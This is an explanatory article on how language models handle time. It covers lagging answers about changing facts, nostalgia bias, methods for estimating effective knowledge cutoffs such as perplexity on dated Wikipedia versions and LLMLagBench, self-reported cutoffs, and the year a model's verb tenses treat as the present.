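They then tried to make Llama 2 70B answer as of a chosen year. One method added the words "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five example questions answered correctly for that year. Another fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with the answers for the target year, without mentioning any year. A third, adaptive method trained the model to give the latest answer it seemed to have learned for each question.

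| Version of Llama 2 70B | Score for 2021 | Score for 2022 | Best match with any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted with 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning a model to answer as of 2022 raised its score for that year by 62%, and prompting raised it by almost as much. Fine-tuning also worked for an earlier year, multiplying the score for 2010 by up to 2.8.

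These gains allow a rough comparison of how fully the unmodified model used its knowledge of different years. Its score for 2010 was only about 36% of the score after fine-tuning to 2010, compared with 68% for 2021 and 62% for 2022. It used much less of its knowledge of 2010 than of the last two years, so its answers favoured recent years. They also lagged behind, because the model left a considerable share of its knowledge of those two years unused.

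Ordinary assistant training doesn't necessarily remove the lag. Tülu 2 70B, an assistant made from Llama 2, scored 16.2 for 2022, slightly below Llama 2. Fine-tuning data can also introduce a lag. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions, an older collection of questions and answers, its replies shifted towards 2017. They suspect much of the information in that collection dates from around then.

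### Stored but not preferred

The fine-tuning gains indicate that Llama 2 had already stored many of the newer facts but answered with older ones by default. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model could not simply have memorised the test answers during fine-tuning. The gains were also no larger for test questions that resembled the training questions.

The model might instead have learned how to phrase short answers. To check this, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same kind of questions, in the same format, but with answers from randomly chosen years. This generally did not move its answers towards recent years.

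Fine-tuning to 2022 barely changed the score for the best match with any year, which was 55.4 compared with 55.9 before. The model gave about as many answers that were right at some time, but more of them were right in 2022. This is further evidence that fine-tuning did not mainly teach the model new facts, which should have raised the any-year score too.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on only the training questions it could already answer correctly in at least some attempts. It scored 20.5 for 2022, compared with 19.8 when they used all the training questions. They take this as confirmation that fine-tuning activates existing knowledge, but a difference of 0.7 points is weak evidence.

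Preference explains only part of the lag. Even after fine-tuning, the score for 2022 was only half the score when an answer could match any year. Some of this gap is an artefact, because the test questions had about 17 different answers on average, so a wrong guess had many chances to match one. But Llama 2 also did better when fine-tuned and tested on 2010, 2015 or 2019 than on 2022 or 2023, and 2019 gave the best result. This suggests that it both knew less about the final years and used that knowledge less readily.

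Old text can also mislead a model when it appears in the prompt. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) tested models on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, with and without the accompanying passages. Models often switched to older answers when given outdated passages. BoolQ is a reading-comprehension test, though, so a model that follows the passage is arguably doing what the test requires.

Llama 2 was released in 2023, and no one appears to have published a test of the leading 2026 models on the same undated questions, so the size of their lag is unknown.

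### Questions that name a year

In *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) found a similar rise and fall in accuracy on questions that include a date, though these should be easier because the model doesn't have to guess which year the user means. They tested models from 2022 and 2023, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and two smaller open models, Alpaca 7B and RedPajama 7B.

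About 27,000 questions generated from *New York Times* articles covered the earlier period, 1987 to 2007. Accuracy improved slightly over those two decades and was highest for 2005 to 2007. Questions about facts such as a footballer's club or a country's head of government covered the later period, 2010 to 2020. Accuracy on these rose to peaks in 2015 and 2017 and then declined, although the training data of all three models ran to 2021 or later.

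Wallat and colleagues suggest that older facts were still more common in the training text than their replacements, because websites update gradually. They use the term *temporal inertia* for the resulting error, in which a model gives the outdated answer. Alpaca, for instance, answered that Tom Brady played for the New England Patriots in 2020, the year he left them for Tampa Bay after two decades. In another error, *time invariance*, a model gives the same answer whatever year the question names. RedPajama 7B put Cristiano Ronaldo at Real Madrid in every year.

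| Error | How Wallat and colleagues measured it | Alpaca 7B | text-davinci-003 | RedPajama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal inertia | Failure to adapt to the latest change in a fact | 12.7% | 18.8% | 9.2% |
| Time invariance | Same answer for every year | 21.4% | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| Temporal shift | Answer from just before or after the right one | 5.0% | 6.3% | 3.9% |

Time invariance was by far the most common of these errors. In the invented example, the model would make this error by answering "Baker" for 2012, 2018 and 2023. This differs from a preference for the past, since a model that always named the latest club would also be invariant.

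The models did make some use of years. When Wallat and colleagues replaced the years in the newspaper questions with random ones, performance fell by 40% for Alpaca and 53% for text-davinci-003. Most of those questions concern a particular event, which the year helps to identify. For a fact that changes repeatedly, the model has to use the year to override its association between a person and the most familiar answer, which seems to be harder.

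Models with later training data can still give outdated or invented answers. Elbadry and colleagues tested six models with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024 on 3,511 questions, each about a particular year. They distinguish recalling a former holder of a position from *confabulation*, an answer that matches nobody who ever held it. A linear probe on the models' activations could tell these two errors apart with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Outdated answers therefore usually differ internally from invented ones, even if both sound equally confident.

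Whether models do better on recent decades than on the distant past also depends on the questions. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a test of everyday knowledge in French, models did best on historical and timeless questions and worse on the 2000s to the 2020s. The decline was smaller for several of the larger models.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the newspaper results. Quiz questions about distant centuries tend to be about famous people and events that writers still discuss, while many of the recent ones were about popular culture and news, two of the test's weakest categories. The newspaper questions are a fairer comparison in this respect, because the researchers drew them from the same kind of source for every year. But they cover only two decades and show only a slight improvement, so they are modest evidence that models know recent decades better.

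### Nostalgia and neophilia

*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced names for the two possible biases. *Nostalgia bias* is an over-reliance on historical data, and *neophilia bias* is an overemphasis on novelty and future trends. In the paper's main test, a model shows nostalgia if it answers questions about the past significantly more accurately than questions about the present, and neophilia if it answers them significantly less accurately.

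They collected 2,769 questions from Good Judgment Open, a forecasting website, with the earliest from September 2015 and the latest closing in October 2024. One asks for the range in which President Biden's approval rating would fall on a given date. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy in two periods with the statistic

z = (a₁ − a₀) / √[a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₀(1 − a₀)/n₀]

Here a₁ is accuracy on the older questions, a₀ is accuracy on questions close to the model's release, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of questions in each group. A large positive z indicates nostalgia and a large negative z indicates neophilia.

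The table counts the results for 30 models. In each row, the comparison is with questions from the 20 months before the model's release.

| Age of the older questions at release | Nostalgia | Neophilia | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 months | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| 40 to 60 months | 17 | 1 | 12 |
| 60 to 80 months | 21 | 0 | 9 |

Chance alone would produce four or five significant results in each direction across 90 comparisons at the 5% level. The three cases of neophilia are therefore not evidence of a real effect. Chance can't explain as many as 51 cases of nostalgia, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that models prefer older knowledge.

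However, a difference in accuracy doesn't establish a preference. The researchers used each model's release date as its cutoff, although training data end earlier. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, ten months after its pretraining data ended, so half of its 20-month "present" lies outside those data. Even an unbiased model would do worse on those ten months because its pretraining data don't cover them.

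This problem can't explain why nostalgia became more common as the questions got older, since every row uses the same present. But the older questions may have been easier. All the models answered the same pool of questions, so any difference in difficulty would affect them all. Comparing the models with human forecasters on the same questions would help separate difficulty from bias.

Zhu and colleagues also report that every model's accuracy peaked before 2020, in many cases in early 2016. The exact dates may be unreliable, because the list includes peaks in January and July 2015, before the first question appeared on the website.

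A second test measured how well models predicted new text instead of asking them questions. Zhu and colleagues used bits per character, which is related to perplexity but averages over characters instead of tokens. Higher values mean worse prediction, and they count it as nostalgia when the value is higher for newer text from before a model's release. They found stronger nostalgia on BBC news than on Wikipedia.

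This difference probably comes from what the texts are about. GPT-4o classified about 500 texts from each source, labelling 92% of the BBC articles as recent and 98% of the Wikipedia articles as historical. Models could have learned the history in the Wikipedia articles from older sources.

### Writing from within the past

Recent text also affects how a model writes when asked to imitate an earlier period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens compared GPT-4o with GPT-1914, a small model they had trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. Both models continued passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A separate model, trained to estimate when a text was written, then dated the continuations.

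The estimated dates peaked in the early twentieth century for authentic passages and for GPT-1914, but in the twenty-first for GPT-4o, even though the prompt gave the year of the book and asked for the same style. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model's dates and those of the authentic passages, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.006 for GPT-1914 and 0.310 for GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o 20 example passages instead of one didn't reduce the divergence, which was then 0.350.

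One of the passages, from 1913, discusses using cold light in photography. GPT-4o continued it by writing about wildlife and candid photography, while GPT-1914 wrote about collodion and gelatine plates. But GPT-1914, with only 774 million parameters, was less coherent.

Fine-tuning a smaller version of GPT-4o on about 2,000 passages from the period cut its divergence to 0.002. In a further experiment, experts saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick the one from a real historical source. They chose the authentic passage 56% of the time, a fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and an answer from one of the two unmodified models 14% of the time. People were harder to fool than the date estimator, which had probably relied on coarse features of style.

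Newer models are much better at this task. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) released a benchmark of 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. The questions draw on 187 historical texts and usually specify a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. Some ask for a missing sentence or phrase, some for a new passage that fits the context, and others for facts or inferences.

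The benchmark has two scoring methods. *Likelihood scoring* checks whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. It requires access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers applied it only to open models. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Missing text | New passages | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930 13B (base) | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
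| Talkie web 13B (base) | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

Talkie 1930, which was trained only on text written before 1931, scores highest in every column. A model of the same size trained on web text finds less than half as many of the missing passages. Underwood and colleagues explain that models trained mainly on modern text can do worse than random guessing on the longer answers, because they give a wrong answer in modern phrasing a higher probability than an authentic one. This shows recency skew directly, since the method compares the probabilities themselves. Qwen2.5 72B does little better than the 7B version, so a larger model doesn't solve the problem.

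In *free generation*, models write their own answers and another model judges them. The last column shows how far too late, on average, a date estimator dated the writing.

| Model | Missing text | New passages | Knowledge and inference | Years too modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930 13B (instruction-tuned) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
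| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

The commercial models are far ahead on this task, which requires one suitable answer rather than realistic probabilities for everything a writer of 1884 might have said. They can also reason before answering. Talkie 1930 often failed to follow the instructions, even when it only had to fill a gap. The likelihood test did not include GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't show whether historical training would still give an advantage over them on that test.

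The fall from 79 years to 4 means that GPT-4o's failure in 2025 no longer represents what prompting can achieve. GPT-5.4, an intermediate model, even wrote text that looked about two years too old. The specified context contributes to this success, since GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points when it received the right questions with the wrong contexts.

Talkie 1930 also has a recency skew, though a smaller one. Its writing looked 12.6 years too modern, although its training data included nothing from after 1930. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the data probably contain more text from the later decades, because publishers released more books over time.

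The best models still don't write convincingly as people of the period. Their scores for new passages peak at about 72, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged these passages, but its choices agreed with human readers' 69% of the time, about as often as the readers agreed with each other. Underwood and colleagues found that models now tend to exaggerate the differences between the past and the present. Characters in imitations of nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels of the period would not, and the women can become implausibly pious.

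## Where does a model's knowledge actually end?

A model's knowledge ends at different dates for different sources and topics, because its training data comes from collections that stop at different times. For the first version of Llama, released in 2023, Meta used web pages from five Common Crawl batches from 2017 to 2020 and a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022. The model could learn about a 2021 event from Wikipedia but not from those web pages.

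Sources can also drop out of the training data. Cheng and colleagues mention that Common Crawl removed *New York Times* articles from its recent batches over copyright concerns and stopped collecting new ones. A model trained on those batches doesn't necessarily know newer *Times* articles. Text about any event also keeps accumulating for years, so at the cutoff the data will cover a heavily reported election well, but not a change in tax rules from the same month.

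### Finding the version a model predicts best

To measure the effective cutoff for one source, Cheng and colleagues needed documents that changed over time and had known dates. They took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and downloaded the version of each that was current in every month from April 2016 to April 2023, or 85 versions per article. They then computed each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version:

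PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to token xᵢ given the tokens before it. Successive versions of an article share most of their wording, so differences in perplexity between them come mainly from the passages that editors changed.

Some articles turn into something else for a month, such as a redirect to another page. The researchers therefore discarded the lowest and highest 2.5% of the values for each month and averaged the rest. They rescaled these averages, P, so that curves for different models would fit on one chart:

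R = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The effective cutoff is the month in which R reaches 0. The low point is often broad, so Cheng and colleagues recommend treating it as a range of dates.

| Model | Web text used in training | Wikipedia copy used in training | Wikipedia version predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | Up to 2020 | March 2020 | About March 2020 |
| FalconRW | Up to February 2023 | None | About January 2020 |
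| Llama (first version) | 2017 to 2020 | August 2022 | Between 2017 and 2020 |
| RedPajama | 2019 to 2023 | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |

Only the models in the first row have an effective cutoff that matches the date of their Wikipedia copy. Their training data come from the Pile, an open collection that includes that copy three times. The first version of OLMo used more of the recent Common Crawl batches than RedPajama did and had a later effective cutoff, though the C4 web collection, which dates from April 2019, still moved it earlier.

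FalconRW's cutoff date depends on which point of the perplexity curve one picks. Its perplexity was low from late 2019 to early 2021, with the minimum around January 2020. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's non-technical account of the study, describes the cutoff as the point where perplexity starts to rise. By that rule, FalconRW's cutoff would be about a year after that minimum.

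The results hold up well in other respects. Within each of the Pythia and Llama families, models of different sizes had their minimum at the same date, and the dates stayed stable with as few as 100 articles.

Results for news have to be interpreted differently, because an article usually appears once and has no later versions. Cheng and colleagues collected 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020 and tested models whose web data ended in 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020, about when those data end, so the effective cutoff for this source agreed with the stated one.

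### Why old copies outnumber new ones

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and traced the mismatch for Wikipedia to old pages in new crawls and to missed duplicates. For each article, they retrieved the ten closest matches in a corpus and compared them with every monthly version of the article. They counted a match if changing at most about 20% of its characters would turn it into one of those versions, and assigned it to the month of the closest version.

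RedPajama's data includes a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but over 80% of the Wikipedia documents that the search found there were versions from before 2023. The true share may be higher, because the search used the 2023 text as its query and so favoured versions similar to it. FalconRW's developers excluded all of wikipedia.org, but copies of its articles on other websites still got in.

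The duplicates that the software missed often differed very little. In FalconRW, a long passage in two versions of the Qing dynasty article differed only in its reference numbers, because an editor had added a source earlier in the article. In C4, several sentences in two copies of the Natalie Portman article differed only in their line breaks. RedPajama's web data contained ten identical copies of the Adam Sandler article.

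Deduplication can also make a model's knowledge older. EleutherAI trained one set of Pythia models on the Pile and another on a deduplicated version, which removed the deliberate repeats of the March 2020 Wikipedia. The second set lost the sharp minimum at that date and had an earlier effective cutoff. This comparison is the closest the study comes to a controlled experiment, because the two sets of models differ mainly in whether their training data was deduplicated.

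An invented example shows how a recent copy can lose out. Suppose that a company moved its headquarters from Leeds to Bristol in 2021 and to Cardiff in early 2023. A training corpus contains ten copies of its Wikipedia article:

| Source | Copies saying Leeds | Copies saying Bristol | Copies saying Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl, 2019 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Web crawl, 2021 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Web crawl, mid-2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
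| Wikipedia copy, March 2023 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **2** | **2** |

If the model's probabilities match these shares, it gives Leeds a probability of 0.6 and the other two cities 0.2 each. Suppose also that the opening passage has 20 tokens, and that the model gives each of the 19 unchanged ones a probability of 0.5. Perplexity is then

- exp[(19 × ln 2 + ln(1/0.6)) / 20] ≈ 1.98 for the Leeds version
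- exp[(19 × ln 2 + ln(1/0.2)) / 20] ≈ 2.09 for the Bristol and Cardiff versions

The effective cutoff falls in the Leeds period, although the newest source dates from mid-2023. The Wikipedia copy would have to appear six times in the corpus for Cardiff to outnumber Leeds. Removing all identical copies would leave one of each version, which is a tie, but the software may keep all ten if their line breaks or reference numbers differ.

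The example also shows two limits of the method. The perplexities differ by only about 6%, but rescaling turns them into 0 and 1, so the published curves don't show how much better a model predicts one version than another. Cardiff also still appears twice in the training data. An effective cutoff of 2019 for Wikipedia means that text from 2019 dominates, but the model may still have learned later facts.

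The published results cover models released up to early 2024. Cheng and colleagues also tested three models with undisclosed training data. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 had effective cutoffs well before their data ended. Google's Gemma had an effective cutoff of roughly 2021, later than most. Marc Marone, one of the researchers, told Ai2 that they couldn't verify results for closed models as they could for OLMo, whose training data anyone can inspect.

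### Asking about dated events

LLMLagBench, which Pęzik and colleagues released in November 2025, needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial systems. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them into stories, and had DeepSeek-V3 draft about 8,400 questions from the coverage. They kept about a fifth, rejecting those that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. The remaining questions, about seven for each week of news, include when the actor Adan Canto died and who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024.

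The model is prompted to answer concisely and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then compares each answer with the correct one and scores it 0 for no overlap, 1 for part of the correct answer and 2 for all of it. On 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83.

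An algorithm called PELT then looks for dates at which the average score changes abruptly. It divides the series of scores into segments so as to minimise a total cost. For changes in the average, the usual form is

Σ (score − average of its segment)² + β × (number of changes)

Each extra division improves the fit but adds a penalty, β, so the algorithm adds one only if the improvement outweighs the penalty. The number of changes doesn't have to be set in advance. The table shows some of the results. Its stated cutoffs are the ones Pęzik and colleagues list, except for that of gpt-oss-120b.

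| Model | Stated cutoff | Detected drops | Average score before first drop | Refusals after last drop | Self-reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 1.67 | 77% | Oct 2023 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 1.46 | 99% | Oct 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sept 2023 | 1.44 | 86% | Dec 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 1.25 | 95% | Apr 2024 |
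| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Mar 2024, June 2024 | 1.25 | 99% | July 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% | Nov 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | Sept 2023 | 0.72 | 32% | Sept 2021 |

Pęzik and colleagues give July 2024 as OpenAI's stated cutoff for gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI's model card and its developer page, *gpt-oss-120b*, both list June 2024. The detected drop therefore comes nine months before the stated cutoff, not ten.

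After the drop, the model averaged 0.19, no better than guessing can achieve. Pęzik and colleagues looked at another model's answers to 252 questions about events after its cutoff. Through lucky guesses and marking errors, it got full marks on 7.9% and half marks on 10.7%, an average of about 0.27. But the 0.19 is an average over two years of events, most of them later than June 2024, so the first model could still have some knowledge of the first few months.

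### Ignorance or refusal

A refusal presumably scores 0 because it has nothing in common with the correct answer, so a model's average can fall just because it refuses more often. Pęzik and colleagues report refusal rates, so dividing a model's overall average by the share of questions it attempted gives a rough estimate of its average score on those questions.

| Model and period | Average score | Refusals | Estimated score when it answered |
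|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, to Sept 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120b, afterwards | 0.19 | 32.2% | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, to Feb 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Feb 2023 to Dec 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, afterwards | 0.05 | 95.1% | 1.0 |

The answers gpt-oss-120b gave became much worse after September 2023, so refusals can't explain its drop in score. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in February 2023 came entirely from extra refusals, and the answers it did give were as good as before. The model may have had less knowledge of that period and refused the questions it couldn't answer, or post-training may have made it more likely to refuse questions about recent events. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

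Gemini 2.5 Flash's cutoff is harder to determine. The model refused 99% of the questions about events after June 2024, although Google's stated cutoff was January 2025 and the model reported July 2024. A model that has learned to decline questions about events after a certain date would produce this result even if its training data continued for another six months.

### Drops that several models share

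Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops may have been trained in separate stages, such as a first round on data up to early 2023 and a smaller update later. One reason to doubt this is that 11 of the 35 models they tested have a drop dated either 19 or 26 February 2023. Those 11 come from nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, which are unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same fortnight.

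The drop that PELT found for gpt-oss-120b falls on 3 September 2023, the same date as drops in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models. The questions may have become somewhat harder or more obscure around then, or the web data that many developers share may thin out. Harder questions are unlikely to fully explain the drops, since Grok 4 showed none before November 2024, but they could have influenced the exact date. One remedy would be to compare each model's score on a question with the scores of models whose data clearly run much later, and look for drops in the difference.

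The detected date also depends on the model's size. The table compares the last drop in five pairs of models from the same family. Both models in each pair have the same stated cutoff.

| Family | Stated cutoff | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 (Haiku, Opus) | Aug 2023 | Jan 2023 | Aug 2023 |
| GPT-4o (mini, full) | Oct 2023 | Sept 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | Dec 2023 | Mar 2023 | Sept 2023 |
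| gpt-oss (20B, 120B) | June 2024 | July 2023 | Sept 2023 |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 27B) | Aug 2024 | Jan 2024 | May 2024 |

In every pair, the smaller model's last drop comes earlier than the larger model's, by five weeks to seven months. If both models in a pair had the same training data, the difference must come from what they retained. Events in the final months have the fewest reports, and a small model probably needs more repetition to retain a fact. The benchmark therefore measures when a model stops answering news questions well, which can be much earlier than the end of its training data.

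### Asking the model itself

Models usually give too early a date when asked for their knowledge cutoff. Of the 23 models for which Pęzik and colleagues list a stated cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date when asked, and the other 6 gave the same date. GPT-4o mini's answer was two years early, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 19 months early.

These self-reported dates don't seem to come from any inspection of what the model knows. Mistral Medium 3 gave December 2023 and Mistral Medium 3.1 gave November 2024, although both models' scores dropped at the same points, February 2023 and July 2024. All four Llama models repeated Meta's official date, even though their scores dropped months before that date. A developer can teach a model its official cutoff through examples or default instructions, which would explain such matches.

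Why models give cutoff dates that are too early remains conjecture, because nobody has yet published a test that isolates the causes. For gpt-oss-120b, Pęzik and colleagues suggest that post-training made the model overly cautious about its knowledge, or that it is bad at judging how far that knowledge extends. A model might also give too early a date because its training data contains little text about the last months before the cutoff. That could explain an error of a few months, but gpt-oss-120b's scores did not drop until two years after the cutoff it gave.

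Another possibility is that models repeat what older assistants said about themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family of models that powered the original ChatGPT, had a stated cutoff of September 2021, and web text since 2022 contains many of ChatGPT's replies. Both gpt-oss models gave September 2021 as their cutoff, as did OpenChat 3.5, an open model from another developer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two answers. This explanation would account for models from three developers giving the same date, but so would a shared source of post-training examples. Researchers could test this by removing older assistants' replies from a training corpus, or by fine-tuning one base model on two sets of examples that differ only in the cutoff they mention.

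### What developers publish

In April 2026, Anthropic listed a reliable knowledge cutoff of August 2025 and a training data cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a gap of five months. The dates for Claude Haiku 4.5 were February and July 2025, also five months apart. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026 for both dates, two months before the model's release in July. If text about recent events takes time to accumulate, that model's knowledge of May 2026 should still be thinner than its knowledge of 2025, but there seems to be no independent test of this yet.

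In September 2025, Anthropic listed only a training data cutoff in its main table, but noted in a footnote that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had training data through November 2024 and reliable knowledge only through October. A month later, Anthropic was defining both the training data cutoff and the reliable knowledge cutoff, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its example.

Anthropic does not use these labels consistently across its pages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that the model learned from data up to August 2025, but the developer documentation gives that month as the date for reliable knowledge. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the same help page uses the later training data date. Claude Sonnet 4 has also had two different dates. In July 2025, Anthropic described its knowledge as most reliable up to March 2025, but a few months later Pęzik and colleagues took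 a stated cutoff of January 2025 from the company's documentation. The January date fits the detected drop in December 2024 better.

Anthropic's current models overview lists a single date, June 2026, for each of its four latest models and refers readers to the Transparency Hub for the two separate cutoffs. But the summaries of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 that Anthropic published there in October 2026 describe the kinds of training data without giving a cutoff.

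OpenAI and Google publish one date per model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Google's stated cutoffs, as Pęzik and colleagues list them, include June 2024 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic publishes two dates, one for reliable knowledge and one for training data, and "knowledge cutoff" could mean either. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists the reliable knowledge date under that label, not the later training data date. Comparing it with OpenAI's or Google's date may therefore mean comparing different things.

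### Why the dates disagree

| Date | What it measures | Main reason it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Month of lowest perplexity | The version of a source that the model predicts best | Old copies can outnumber a recent one that the model has also seen |
| Drop in scores on dated questions | When the model stops giving correct answers about the news | Refusals, harder questions and small model size can all make it earlier |
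| Self-reported cutoff | What the model has learned to say about itself | It may come from an official date or from another assistant's replies |
| Stated training data cutoff | The latest data the developer used | It gives no indication of how much of the data is recent |
| Stated reliable knowledge cutoff | The developer's judgement of where good coverage ends | Developers don't explain how they arrive at it |

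The tense a model chooses for its verbs provides yet another estimate, one that depends on which years it treats as past.

Two of these dates can differ by years and both be correct. Cheng and colleagues used perplexity to find that the Wikipedia text Llama 2 predicts best dates from long before the end of its training data, but fine-tuning experiments by Zhao and colleagues indicate that the model had also learned newer facts.

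The right measure depends on what a user needs to know. One could compute a model's perplexity on dated versions of a regulation to find out which version it is likely to recite. Direct questions about an amendment, and about other amendments from the same months, would be more informative for checking whether the model has any information about it at all. LLMLagBench is a poor guide to specialised subjects because its questions come entirely from British and American news outlets, with just over half from the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*. Even for news, the cutoff date it estimates may not apply to other countries. Pęzik and colleagues plan to test this with national versions of the benchmark, starting with Polish news.

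## What year does a model take the present to be?

The answer depends on the measure, and Van Adrichem and colleagues define two. The *associative current year* is the year at which a model's verbs switch from past tense to present or future, and the *declarative current year* is the year the model names when asked for the current year. Before any assistant training, OLMo 2 1B has an associative current year of 2023, but the years it names average 2011. After fine-tuning, the two measures nearly agree, but they come from different training data and seem to depend on different computations.

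### The year at which verbs change tense

To find the associative current year, the researchers gave a model the words "In [year] there" for one year after another and recorded its probabilities for the next word. English forces a choice of tense at this point. "In 1960 there" almost has to continue with a past-tense verb, and "In 2040 there" with a future one. The probabilities of "was" and "were" add up to p(past), and those of "is", "are" and "will" add up to p(future). Present-tense forms go into the second group because English also uses them for the future, as in "In 2030 there is a World Cup". The associative current year is the first year y in the tested range for which

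p_y(past) < p_y(future)

The table works through this definition with invented probabilities.

| Year in the prompt | was | were | is | are | will | Past | Present or future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 2021 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 2022 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 2023 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
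| 2024 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.78 |

This model's associative current year is 2023. The other 7% of the probability goes to words outside the list. In the real models, the five verbs received more than 90% of the probability on average, so the definition leaves little out.

The size of the lead doesn't matter under this definition. If four percentage points in the row for 2022 moved from past to present, the totals would be 0.46 for past and 0.47 for present, and the associative current year would change to 2022. The estimate can therefore be unstable for a model whose two totals stay close for several years.

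Van Adrichem and colleagues checked that the switch doesn't depend on one phrase. Six other prompts, including "In the magic show in [year], there magically", gave a similar shift. They also tried sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2015" and "The mood is celebratory in 2015", and compared the probabilities of the whole sentences. The ratio of these probabilities equals the model's odds of past over present tense given the year, so the comparison tests the same association. All six models they tested this way shifted from past to present.

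### Thirteen base models

The researchers compared the associative current year with the end of the training data in 13 base models of 1 to 20 billion parameters. They also ran a version with months, using the prompt "In [year] [month] there", and compared both versions with Cheng and colleagues' method, which finds the month of lowest perplexity on Wikipedia.

| Model | End of training data | Lowest perplexity | Associative current year | Same, with months |
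|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Sept 2020 | Mar 2020 | 2020 | Jan 2021 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Sept 2020 | Mar 2020 | 2020 | Jan 2021 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Sept 2020 | Mar 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Sept 2020 | Mar 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| GPT-J 6B | Sept 2020 | Mar 2020 | 2019 | Nov 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | Feb/Mar 2023 | Feb/Mar 2020 | 2022 | Jan 2023 |
| FalconRW 7B | Jan/Feb 2023 | Jan 2020 | 2021 | May 2022 |
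| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 | Jan 2023 |
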